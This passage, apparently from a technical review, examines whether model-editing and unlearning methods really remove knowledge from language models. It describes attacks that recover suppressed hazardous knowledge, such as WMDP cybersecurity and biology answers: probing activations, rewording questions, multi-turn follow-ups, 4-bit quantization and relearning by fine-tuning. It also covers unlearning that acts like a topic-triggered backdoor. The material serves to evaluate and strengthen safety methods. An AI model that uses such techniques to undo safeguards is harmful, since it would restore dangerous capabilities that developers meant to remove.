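SDF and the usual unlearning methods have no comparable calculation. Training on their examples changes weights that the model also uses to answer many other questions, and the developer has to ask those questions to find out how the training affected the answers. SDF has the best record on the consequences that the researchers tested, which is evidence that it would handle similar facts and questions well but does not guarantee it.

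Retraining a model without the unwanted documents guarantees that those documents influence none of its answers, but the model may still answer "Paris" because of what it learned from the remaining documents.

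## What remains inside the model after an edit or unlearning

Developers can't ask a model every question, so some researchers look for the old knowledge in its activations and weights. They usually find a good deal of it. The implications depend on whether the model can still use that knowledge or whether only an outsider with the right tools can read it.

### Reading the middle layers

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations at one layer. If the probe correctly answers questions outside its training data, the activations probably contain information about those answers, regardless of what the model writes.

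The logit lens needs no training. It converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token scores with the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer, skipping the layers in between. Suppose that "Paris" scores 6 and "Rome" scores 2 at layer 20 of a changed model, and that later layers subtract 5 from "Paris" and add 3 to "Rome". The final scores are 1 and 5, so with only these two candidates the model answers "Rome" with a probability of 98 per cent, even though the logit lens still ranks "Paris" first at layer 20.

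A probe can succeed even if the model has not kept the knowledge, because the probe may learn the answers during its own training. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses linear probes because such simple classifiers are less likely to do this, but cautions that they still might. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem by training and testing the probe on different data. Its models learn an artificial grammar in which several rules can stand for the same symbol, and are then fine-tuned on text that leaves out some of those rules. The probe learns to identify symbols from the remaining rules only, and the researchers then test it on the deleted ones. It can do well only if the model still represents the deleted rules, and in the same way as the others.

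### Traces of an edited fact

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used ROME and MEMIT to delete facts from GPT-J, one at a time. They chose facts that the model knew and could state in a single token, 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. Their standard edit replaced the answer with the word "dummy".

They then tried to recover the answers as two kinds of attacker would. One can only ask questions and collect replies, while the other has the weights and can read the activations as the model runs. Each gets twenty guesses, since an attacker can sometimes check several passwords or harass someone at several possible addresses. A person who asked for their address to be deleted would also object if it appeared in a list of twenty.

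The attacker with the weights used the logit lens to list tokens that stood out in the middle layers. The table shows how many CounterFact answers each attacker found, in per cent, taking the better of two ways of reading the layers:

| Edit | Found in the middle layers | Found by rewording the question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, "dummy" as target | 38 | 29 |
| ROME, false answer as target | 99.8 | 20 |
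| ROME, with defence | 2.4 | 28 |
| MEMIT, "dummy" as target | 73 | 49 |
| MEMIT, false answer as target | 98.8 | 36 |
| MEMIT, with defence | 39 | 51 |

When MEMIT made the edits on zsRE, the attacker with access to the weights found the old answer in 89 per cent of cases. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make the old answer easier to find, but they note that MEMIT's edits may have been weaker.

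After edits that installed a false answer on CounterFact, the true answer could still be found inside the model almost every time. One possible reason is that a vector strong enough to make the model output "Rome" also raises the scores of other cities, including "Paris". With the editing method ROME, the true answer could be found only 45 per cent of the time on zsRE, so the effect depends on the data.

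Some of these successes don't require the model to have retained the deleted fact, because a list of twenty sensible candidates for a country or a person's native language will often include the right one. A single guess is much less likely to be right this way, but it still succeeded 18 per cent of the time with ROME.

The defence in the table extends the edit to the middle layers, changing the weights so that the logit lens gives a nearly even spread of probabilities at each layer. With ROME, this almost stopped the fact from being recovered from the middle layers, though accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 6.3 points instead of 3.8. It gave no protection against reworded questions. Patil and colleagues also tried including reworded questions in the edit, but this protected only against those exact wordings. A much more aggressive edit made rewording less effective, but accuracy on neighbouring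 facts fell by 27.8 points.

Edited weights can reveal an edit even without a prompt about the changed fact. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked without the original matrix or any information about which fact had changed. They trained a model on 600 matrices edited with ROME to output the answer that each edit had installed. On new edits, it was correct in 99 per cent of cases for GPT2-XL, 98 for GPT-J, 96 for Llama-3-8B and 91 for Qwen2.5-7B. ROME tends to make the new answer excessively probable, and Youssef and colleagues think this is why it is so easy to identify.

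Youssef and colleagues also tried to undo 310 ROME edits. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to a model's weights, and the addition is often large enough to stand out from the rest of the edited matrix. When they filtered out the most prominent components, GPT2-XL returned to its original next word in up to 94 per cent of cases, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B in 80 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B in 63 per cent. They did not supply the original answers, so the information needed to produce them must have survived, either in the rest of the edited matrix or in other layers. In those cases ROME had changed the answer but only suppressed the old knowledge. Youssef and colleagues intend the method for people who suspect that an edit has planted a falsehood in a model, but the result also means that a ROME edit may not remove a fact that someone wants gone.

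Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves traces. According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap gave a Claude model 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, some of which were implanted false facts, and asked it to find out what each had learned. It was right in 40 per cent of audits when it could see only the models' outputs. Its accuracy rose to 61 per cent when it could also push a model further in the direction that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75 per cent when it had readings from individual neurons as well. The figures combine many kinds of behaviour, so we can't tell from them how often it would catch an implanted false fact.

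### Twenty-three unlearned models

The same two researchers examined 23 publicly available models from which other people had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge by unlearning. As the developers had hoped, the models' scores on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions had fallen towards the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and their general performance had held up.

Shone and Dunlap then scored the questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer, instead of asking for a letter. The model therefore no longer had to connect the right answer with the right letter. For a question about where the Eiffel Tower stands, this would mean comparing the probabilities of "Paris", "Rome", "Madrid" and "Vienna".

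In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still came first on most of the questions the original model had got right. Random guessing would put it first on a quarter of them. As with the exam scores, a reference model would probably do better than chance, especially since the questions the original model got right are likely to include the easier ones. How much better is unknown, so the result doesn't show exactly how much knowledge survived.

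The study attributes the low exam scores to two mechanisms. In one, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times as strongly on cybersecurity text as they did before unlearning, but remain weak on other text. Each neuron's output lies along a fixed line, so the extra activation adds a large vector unrelated to the question. Suppose the answer contributes a vector of length 1 to the residual stream, and one of these neurons adds a perpendicular vector whose length grows from 0.1 to 5. After later layers rescale their input to length 1, the answer's component falls from 0.995 to 0.196, even though its original contribution is unchanged.

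Shone and Dunlap compare this mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off in a model. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity. RMU is designed to disrupt the model's activations in much this way, but Infobae reports that the best-scoring methods in general behaved like a backdoor.

A further experiment supports this account. Unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the models' internal signal in one overall direction whenever they processed cybersecurity questions. According to 凤凰网, cancelling that shift raised the share of questions on which the correct answer came first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. If those shares refer to the same questions as the main result, these models were among the nine that had seemed to forget more thoroughly. Failing the second test therefore does not prove that the knowledge was removed either.

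In the other mechanism, the model appears to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it shortly before the output. The study found this with gradient ascent, NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, and TAR, a method that aims to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. These methods strengthened neurons that are active on every kind of text, by a factor of 3 to 50 in most cases and by several hundred with TAR. Because these neurons aren't specific to cybersecurity, the damage spreads to unrelated text.

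In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap also restored a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers then ranked first again. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

Shone and Dunlap suspect that the best-scoring methods hide knowledge in this way because a method that really removed it might do badly on today's tests. The WMDP exam asks about many facts that the texts in the forget set do not contain, so removing only what those texts say would leave the model's score fairly high. To bring the score down, a method has to make the model fail on anything that resembles cybersecurity, and a few neurons that detect the subject can do that. If this is right, developers who choose an unlearning method by its WMDP score may be choosing the one that builds the most effective backdoor.

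The study did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It covered public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. Inc. Russia points out that the results apply to particular models and methods, so they do not prove that complete removal is impossible.

### Networks small enough to read in full

In a large model, researchers have to use probabilities and the behaviour of neurons to infer what knowledge has survived. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided this by using two-layer networks whose knowledge they could read directly from the weights. Each network learns a logical formula. One formula is true if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if all the inputs in any of three other groups are on. Each group, or clause, represents a concept. Some neurons in the first layer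 develop large weights on exactly the inputs of a clause, and others suppress false positives.

The researchers made each network forget a clause by gradient ascent, by distillation into a new network that learned only from the other clauses, or by a task vector. The task vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. They chose settings at which the network no longer recognised the clause at all but still recognised the rest.

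They then compared the weights for the forgotten clause before and after unlearning, using cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. After gradient ascent, the distance was 0.000 for the neurons that detect clauses and 0.002 for those that suppress false alarms. After unlearning with the task vector, the distances were 0.004 and 0.017. The networks no longer recognised the clause, but their encoding of it had hardly changed.

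For example, suppose a neuron gives each of the clause's four inputs a weight of 1 and fires when the total exceeds 3.5. It detects the clause because it fires only when all four inputs are active, which brings the total to 4. If unlearning reduces each weight to 0.85, the total never exceeds 3.4 and the neuron never fires. But the neuron still weights the same four inputs equally, so the cosine distance is 0.

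For the distilled networks, both distances were close to 1. This is weaker evidence of removal than it may seem, because a new network can arrange its neurons differently even for clauses it has learned. But the distilled networks were also slower to relearn the clause in further training, just as the distilled language models described earlier were slower to relearn Korean. Kodama and colleagues leave to future work how far their results apply to larger models.

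### Whether the model can use what a probe can read

In an MIT thesis, *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang (2025) studied language models that had forgotten a task through fine-tuning on random labels. The effect on new examples varied widely. Models that had forgotten how to judge whether one sentence follows from another also gave uninformative answers to new examples. Models trained on science questions with random labels still answered other science questions accurately, but began to give random answers about whether one sentence follows from another. Even when forgetting extended to new examples, linear probes could still perform the task reliably from the models' activations.

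This doesn't mean that the models could still perform the task. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that probes test for information "independent of whether the model uses this information for prediction". This objection applies especially to tasks like Zhang's, where both sentences are in the prompt, because any activations that preserve their meaning may give a classifier enough to learn the task on its own. A probe can't infer a forgotten phone number from the wording of a question this way.

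Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proved that a model's final vector can contain information that its output never reveals. Suppose this vector consists of two numbers, a and b, and the model scores "2004" at a + 3b and both "2005" and "2012" at 3b. The second number adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. It could therefore encode the correct year without affecting the model's answer. In general, their theorem states that

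information about the answer in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

where μ is the average position along some direction in the final vector for a given answer, and Var(μ) is how much that position varies between answers. The number ε measures how unevenly a step in that direction changes the scores. In the example ε is 0, so the output reveals nothing about b, however much b reveals about the year. The theorem assumes that the other variation in the vector is random and independent of the answer, and it shows only that such a gap is possible.

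To look for the gap in practice, they trained a probe at each layer on part of the forget set to write out whole answers, then tested it on the rest. They did this for several unlearning methods on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE (a benchmark of news and books). When asked in what year a comedian had hosted a stag party for Elton John, Llama-2-7B answered "2004" after NPO, but the probe at layer 28 produced the correct "2005". The answer was no longer recoverable at the last layer, which suggests that the layers in between suppressed it. This agrees with what Shone and Dunlap found for NPO using a different method.

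The probe also recovered sensitive content where linear probes had suggested successful forgetting, as they had for RMU. But it is much more powerful than a linear probe for multiple-choice answers. For Llama-2-7B, it has about 131 million adjustable weights, one for each pairing of a vocabulary token with a number in the residual stream. A reference model might also do well on some questions. For example, a model that had never seen the news article could have guessed the year of the party, because Elton John entered a civil partnership in December 2005.

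Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, trains probes at several layers to find the answers while training the model to defeat those probes. In the example, the model then answered "2012" and the probe produced nonsense. Experience with edits is a reason for caution. Another defence that Patil and colleagues tried cut the success rate of the attack it was designed against to 4 per cent on CounterFact, but a slightly different way of reading the same layers still recovered 20 per cent of the answers.

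The logit lens answers part of the objection about probes, because it uses the model's own output matrix and can't learn the answers itself. But it doesn't show that the later layers could use the information it finds. Experiments in which the model itself produces the answer or gives it the highest probability are better evidence. The 14 unlearned models gave the correct answers the highest probability, and Youssef and colleagues recovered the original outputs by filtering an edited matrix. The strongest evidence is the experiment with K-FADE and CUT, in which the researchers cancelled one overall shift and the correct answer came first on many more questions. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the models must have kept the information needed to choose those answers, in a form they could use once the shift was cancelled.

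If the removed knowledge is a phone number, it hardly matters whether the model can still use it, because an attacker who has the weights can read the number from them and needs nothing more. Help with a cyberattack usually requires the model to combine many facts, apply them to an unfamiliar system and correct its own mistakes, so a list of likely words from the middle layers would be of little use. Models that can still rank correct answers first have kept something more useful, but these experiments did not test whether they could use it in a long task.

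## What brings the knowledge back

Measurements of a model's internals are indirect evidence that it could still use its old knowledge. A more direct test is to change the conditions and see whether the old answers return. Anyone who can talk to a model can change the questions. Someone who has the weights can also compress them or train them further, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights.

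### New questions

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about all 200 authors, then made it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They measured forget quality, the p-value from TOFU's comparison with a reference model. Two methods that work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged scored 0.27 and 0.41 for two authors, but below 0.01 for 20. NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, and AltPO, which also trains the model towards plausible alternative answers, scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on all three tasks. RMU scored between 0.47 and 0.77.

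The team then attacked the four methods that change weights, using the version of the task with two forgotten authors. A second language model rewrote each of the 40 questions in eight styles, including role play, appeals to authority and multiple choice, and revised its attempts when they failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The leak rate was 72.8 per cent after NPO, 74.7 after SimNPO, 75.3 after AltPO and 84.3 after RMU, compared with 87.5 per cent for the model with no unlearning. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), the team's November post on Microsoft Research's blog, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

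Part of the gap comes from the forgetting test. With 40 questions, a forget quality of 0.919 is compatible with a difference of about 0.14 between the two sets of truth ratios, by the approximation given earlier. Forget quality also compares the probabilities of prepared answers and does not check what the model writes. When questions were rewritten in the style closest to a plain question, the models leaked in 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of cases, about as often as with most of the elaborate styles, so they may have leaked answers to plain questions too.

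The leak rates are uncertain too. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the automatic verdict was right for seven. In one of the errors, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the reply still scored 0.74. The study also gives no leak rate for a reference model, which would get some answers right by guessing. Its main example of a leak is that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name. But guessing cannot explain every case, because one treated model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style.

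Translation seemed to recover much less. When the team asked the plain questions in seven other languages, only 3 per cent of replies leaked. But they measured leaks by word overlap, which may have missed some. If they compared the replies with English answers, a correct reply in Arabic or Hindi would have shared almost no words with them. The leak rate in both languages was exactly zero for every method.

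Ordinary conversation can bring answers back without any attempt to trick the model. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked treated models the WMDP biology questions and then followed up. In one version, they asked the model to reconsider its answer. In another, they told the model when it was wrong and removed the option it had chosen. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent correct:

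| Treatment | First answer | After a request to reconsider | Second attempt at wrong answers, three options left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 25.8 | 48.2 | 66.7 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 25.0 | 51.1 | 59.9 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 |

A request to reconsider contains no information about the right answer, yet it roughly doubled accuracy after gradient ascent and NPO.

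The baseline for the last column is 33 per cent, the score expected from guessing among three options. By the formula used earlier for WMDP scores, the untreated model knew about 56 per cent of the answers, so it would score about 71 per cent if every question had three options. It scored only 48.9 here because it was retrying the questions it found hardest. The model treated with gradient ascent had answered almost at random the first time, so its wrong answers covered easy and hard questions alike. Its score of 66.7 per cent, close to 71, therefore suggests that most of the knowledge was still available. Asking the second model, Zephyr-7B, to reconsider had much less effect, raising accuracy from 24.9 to 29.2 per cent after gradient ascent with the KL penalty.

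Some of what the models recovered may have been the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent and NPO had lowered Llama's MMLU score from 57.4 per cent to between 27 and 28 per cent, so the models had lost far more than biology before they were asked to reconsider. Still, they could not have chosen the right biology answers on the second attempt unless the knowledge was in their weights.

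RMU resisted the follow-up questions and kept an MMLU score of 55.2 per cent. But when the MMLU questions came after a conversation about WMDP biology, the score fell to 23.0 per cent, slightly below chance. This fits the evidence in the previous section that some methods work by making the model malfunction whenever it processes text on the forbidden subject. Here the model failed even at unrelated questions once the subject had come up.

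Stronger unlearning reduced recovery in Pan and Wang's tests, but the models also became less likely to change an answer when told it was wrong. Pan and Wang interpret the reduced recovery as rigidity rather than deeper erasure.

RMU leaked the most in the Microsoft study and the least in Pan and Wang's. The Microsoft team asked for written answers about invented authors, while Pan and Wang used multiple-choice questions about biology, and RMU is sensitive to tuning. A method's resistance to one kind of questioning is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

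### Rounding the weights

People often compress a model before running it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. With N bits, a weight can take only a limited number of evenly spaced values, and the program rounds it to the nearest one. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give the spacing as

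step = largest absolute weight in the block / (2^(N−1) − 1)

If the largest weight is 0.7, 4-bit quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, so a weight that unlearning has moved from 0.32 to 0.34 still rounds to 0.3.

At 8 bits the step would be about 0.0055, and the two weights would stay distinct. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that gradient ascent and NPO, combined with a retain loss, typically change weights by less than the 4-bit step. If most weights round to the same values as before unlearning, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original.

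*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) drew attention to how quantization can restore unlearned knowledge. It used gradient ascent with a KL penalty to make a model forget the books in the MUSE benchmark. The model kept 13 per cent of its original knowledge of the books at full precision, but about 89 per cent after quantization. The retain loss is partly responsible for this recovery because it keeps the weights close to their original values.

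Later work found a smaller but still large effect on MUSE's news articles. On average, the unlearned models that Wang, Deng and colleagues examined kept about 13 per cent of the original knowledge at full precision and 54 per cent at 4 bits. The table shows their scores for gradient ascent with a KL penalty, where a higher score means that the model knows more:

| Version of the model | Forgotten articles | Retained articles |
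|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| 4 bits | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| 4 bits, with the 2024 study's remedy | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| 4 bits, with the 2026 remedy | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Rounding also almost doubled the score on the retained articles. This is expected if rounding cancels small updates, because it then undoes the accidental damage along with the forgetting. Gradient ascent without any retain loss made changes large enough to survive rounding, but they ruined the model, leaving both scores at zero before and after rounding.

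Wang, Deng and colleagues put more weight on the shape of the forget loss. They found that unlearning tends to end at a point where the loss curves sharply, so even a small change in the weights has a large effect. For a single weight at a point where the slope is zero,

change in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (change in weight)²

A rounding error of 0.1 changes the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 if it is 1. One remedy therefore rounds the most sensitive weights during unlearning, which pushes training towards a solution that still works after rounding. It also changes only the layers that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.

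*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a 4-bit model retrained without the news articles scored 35.4 on knowledge of them, compared with 54.3 for a 4-bit copy of the original. The score of 50.9 in the table therefore means that rounding brought back most of what unlearning should have removed, while both remedies ended close to the retrained model. With the paper's own method, MASC, the score rose from 19.4 at full precision to 28.8 at 4 bits, still below the retrained model's score.

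The failure is therefore not inevitable, but it is easy to trigger. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* points out that rounding requires no specially written prompts and no training on the forgotten material. Someone who rounds an open-weight model only to make it fit on a laptop could accidentally undo the unlearning.

### Training on other facts

A model that never knew a fact can learn it from text that states it, so relearning a fact this way is little evidence that the model had retained it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to avoid this problem. As 凤凰网 describes it, they fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other facts of the same kind that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent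 of its level before unlearning.

The result is informative because the two groups of facts are independent. One of the datasets consists of twentieth-century events and the years they happened. A model can't infer when a bridge opened from the date of an unrelated treaty. If training on the treaty also brings back the date of the bridge, that date must have been in the weights already, and the training only made it accessible again.

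The 88 per cent figure includes some lucky guesses. If a model had scored 70 per cent on four-option questions before unlearning, 88 per cent of that would be 61.6 per cent. Guessing alone would be expected to score 25 per cent, so the model would have recovered 81 per cent of its advantage over guessing. The facts must also be independent in practice, which is easier to ensure for dates than for biology, where one fact often makes another more likely.

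In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B. They made the model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. RMU cut accuracy on the dates from 68.4 to 33.0 per cent, and fine-tuning brought it back to 64.3. Across dates, biology and cybersecurity, models treated with RMU or a method called MLP Breaking returned to between 75 and 97 per cent of their original accuracy.

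The test also shows why results on invented authors may be too optimistic. Deeb and Roger's work suggests that unlearning can look more robust on facts recently added to a model than on facts from its original training, which is why Sondej, Yang and Mahdi avoid TOFU and MUSE.

### Training on harmless text

An attacker may be able to restore unlearned knowledge without having any of the forgotten facts. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) studied relearning from harmless data. In its test on TOFU, each question gives the title of one of an author's books, and the attack succeeds if the model supplies another. Pan and Wang cite the study as evidence that knowledge can return even after training on data that seem unrelated to the forget set. In an experiment described earlier, training on Wikipedia text also disabled circuit breaking. Xiao and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning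 for an unrelated task undid unlearning. A company could therefore lose the protection by adapting the model to a new task.

In a newer test, harmless text had almost no effect. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) measured the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token of the correct WMDP biology answers. NPO lowered it from 16.0 to 13.7 per cent. Training on 282 harmless biology web pages then raised it to 14.2, while unrelated Wikipedia text left it at 13.7. The biology pages also raised the probability in the untreated model, from 16.0 to 16.6, so the small rise after NPO may not be recovered knowledge.

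This conflicts with the earlier findings less than it seems to. The researchers stopped every unlearning method once the model's predictions on ordinary text had drifted by a small fixed amount. Under that limit, NPO had suppressed very little, so there was little for any training to restore. The effect of harmless text probably depends on both the text and how strongly the method has suppressed the knowledge.

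### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

Further training can also weaken an edit. In the earlier example with two neurons, ROME set the Eiffel Tower's value to (0, 1), which pushes only towards "Rome". If later fine-tuning adds a matrix D to the same layer's weights, the value becomes

v* + Dk*

where k* is the tower's key. Fine-tuning data usually contain nothing about the tower, so nothing in the loss protects the edit or opposes it. A shift of (−0.3) in the push towards "Rome" and 0.3 towards "Paris" gives (0.3, 0.7), and the edit holds. Twice that shift gives (0.6, 0.4), and the layer favours "Paris" again. The risk is greatest when the new data use keys that overlap with the tower's. Changes in other layers matter as well, since they can strengthen whatever support for "Paris" the edit left in place.

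In the experiments described earlier, edits varied widely in how well they survived further changes to the weights. After a long run of ROME edits, almost none of them still worked. The choice of layer can also affect how well an edit lasts. In one test, edits to athletes' sports held up better against training on other athletes' true sports when the edits had changed the layers where the model looks up the sport.

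Rounding should be less likely to undo a single ROME edit than to undo unlearning, because ROME makes a large change to one matrix. Methods that spread smaller changes over several layers may not have this advantage.

### Putting the change where relearning does not reach

The failures so far come from particular methods, so robust unlearning may still be possible in a trained model. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi argue that most methods fail because they change the wrong directions in the model's internal space.

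Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In Llama, the strongest directions on hazardous biology text correspond to broad ideas such as "virus" and "RNA", and to common words such as "the". The weak directions correspond to details that appear in only a few texts. The 50 strongest directions also account for 36 per cent of the variation on harmless biology text, so changing them damages ordinary knowledge.

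Relearning also makes much of its change to the weights along these directions. Sondej and colleagues found that the top 50 accounted for 34 per cent of a simulated attacker's change to the weights, counting only the directions they analysed. The top 50 accounted for 33 to 41 per cent of the change made by existing unlearning methods, so the attacker's training can easily reverse that change.

Xiao and colleagues make a similar argument and derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning reverses:

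share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c × σ² × T is 3 for a strong direction, relearning reverses 95 per cent of the change along it. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps reverses only 3 per cent. By this formula alone, an attacker could reverse 95 per cent of the change along the weaker direction by training for a hundred times as long. Xiao and colleagues argue that the longer training would fail, because the training signals along weak directions tend to cancel out across examples. Their derivation treats the model as approximately linear and assumes that the attacker's data resemble the forget set.

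### RepSelect

RepSelect first calculates the weight change that gradient ascent would make on the forget set. It then finds that change's strongest directions and shrinks them before applying the update once. For each of the top 512 directions,

new component = old component × (smallest of the 512 strengths / this direction's strength)

Suppose there are two such directions, with strengths of 10 and 1, and an activation has components of 5 and 2 along them. RepSelect reduces the first component to 0.5 and leaves the second at 2. The remainder mostly affects details specific to the forget set. By the same measure, only about 6 per cent of RepSelect's change falls within the top 50 directions.

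RepSelect lowered the average token probability of the biology answers from 16.0 to 2.0 per cent. Rounding to 4 bits left the probability at 1.9, and training on harmless biology pages raised it only to 2.1. Training on hazardous facts other than the tested ones raised it to 3.8. After the same training, it was 14.8 for the model treated with NPO and 16.8 for the untreated model. Llama's MMLU score fell only from 64.0 to 63.8 per cent. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect's reduction after relearning was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five existing methods.

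The strict limit on side effects might seem unfair to the older methods, so Sondej and colleagues repeated the biology test with limits up to 30 times looser. After relearning, every older method still left the probability above 11 per cent, while RepSelect left it at 0.5 per cent. But at that setting RepSelect also lowered the model's score on a version of MMLU from 71 to 49. Within the original limit, it did much better than the older methods with only small side effects.

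They also tested RepSelect against attackers who know how it works. One concentrated its training on the weak directions that RepSelect changes, and recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Another removed the 512 strongest directions from its own updates and raised the probability to only 2.7 per cent.

RepSelect removed habits less well than facts. In Llama, it lowered the average token probability of harmful replies about animal abuse from about 20 per cent to 12.8 per cent, but relearning raised it to 17.8 per cent. Sondej and colleagues point out that a small reduction per token compounds over a long answer. If each token is 13 per cent less likely, a particular 50-token answer has about 0.1 per cent of its former probability. But a model can express the same idea in many ways, so the chance of some harmful answer may fall much less.

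### Minor components

Xiao and colleagues target the weak directions differently. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the strongest directions from a layer's output before calculating the forget loss, so the loss rewards changes along the remaining, weaker directions. MCU can be added to existing losses, such as those of RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP's output away from its original direction. It also works alongside Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method that shares two authors with RepSelect and filters the weight updates instead of the loss.

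The table shows accuracy on WMDP questions, in per cent, before and after training on other facts from the same set:

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

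The untreated model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology. Adding MCU alone to RMU helped little, and most of the improvement came from CIR. With both MCU and CIR added, relearning raised the biology score only to about the level of guessing, and the MMLU score was 64.5 per cent, compared with 65.1 before unlearning.

On cybersecurity, MCU cut the rise in score during relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7, but this overstates its benefit. The model without MCU started at 20.2 per cent, below chance, so part of its rise was only a return to chance. The final scores, 37.2 per cent without MCU and 31.6 per cent with it, are a fairer comparison. Removing the strongest directions also worked better than removing the same number of medium-strength or random ones, which supports the explanation as well as the method.

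### How hard the tests pushed

RepSelect and the combination of CIR and MCU are good evidence that developers can make relearning much harder without retraining a model from scratch. They reduce the doubt that the distillation experiments raised, because those experiments tested training on a model's outputs and did not test updates confined to selected directions.

But the attacks were small. In RepSelect's biology test, the attacker trained the model for ten passes over 282 short sentences, whereas the filtered models described earlier withstood training on about 300 million tokens. None of the attacks on RepSelect in these experiments was comparable, so the results cannot show that its models would need as much text as a model that had never learned the subject.

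In both tests, the unlearning method was also given the facts that were later measured, though the attacker was not. RepSelect's forget set contained three paraphrases of the fact behind every biology question, including the questions held back for testing. This is a sensible way to test whether listed facts stay forgotten. But a developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge also needs the model to lose facts that nobody listed, and these results do not measure that.

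## The argument that neither method can yet be relied on for dangerous information

A developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of biological weapons cannot list everything it should forget. This is one of several difficulties that together make a case against relying on editing or unlearning for hazardous knowledge. The case has five premises:

1. Hazardous knowledge is a body of skills and procedures, so a list of edits cannot cover it and a forget set only samples it.
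2. It overlaps with useful science, so removing it widely is costly.
3. Present methods leave much of it recoverable.
4. A determined attacker needs only one route to it, while a test can show only that the routes somebody tried were closed.
5. Users can supply missing pieces in the prompt, and the model can find others by searching or work them out.

If the premises hold, a developer should not treat either method as sufficient by itself, though both may still be useful. Some of the premises matter much more for open-weight models than for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

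### Skills and lists

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge across fields. They consider removing the effect of particular training examples relatively straightforward. Capabilities are the hardest case because no identifiable set of examples produced them. For instance, a model that can work out why an experiment failed may draw on chemistry, statistics and reports of unrelated experiments.

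Editing deals only with the facts a developer lists, which is a serious problem when the information is dangerous. Suppose a developer edits 200 dangerous facts, and 95 per cent of the edits hold when users reword their questions. Ten of those facts are still available. If the subject contains 2,000 such facts, the model still has 1,810 of them, so the edits have dealt with less than a tenth of the total.

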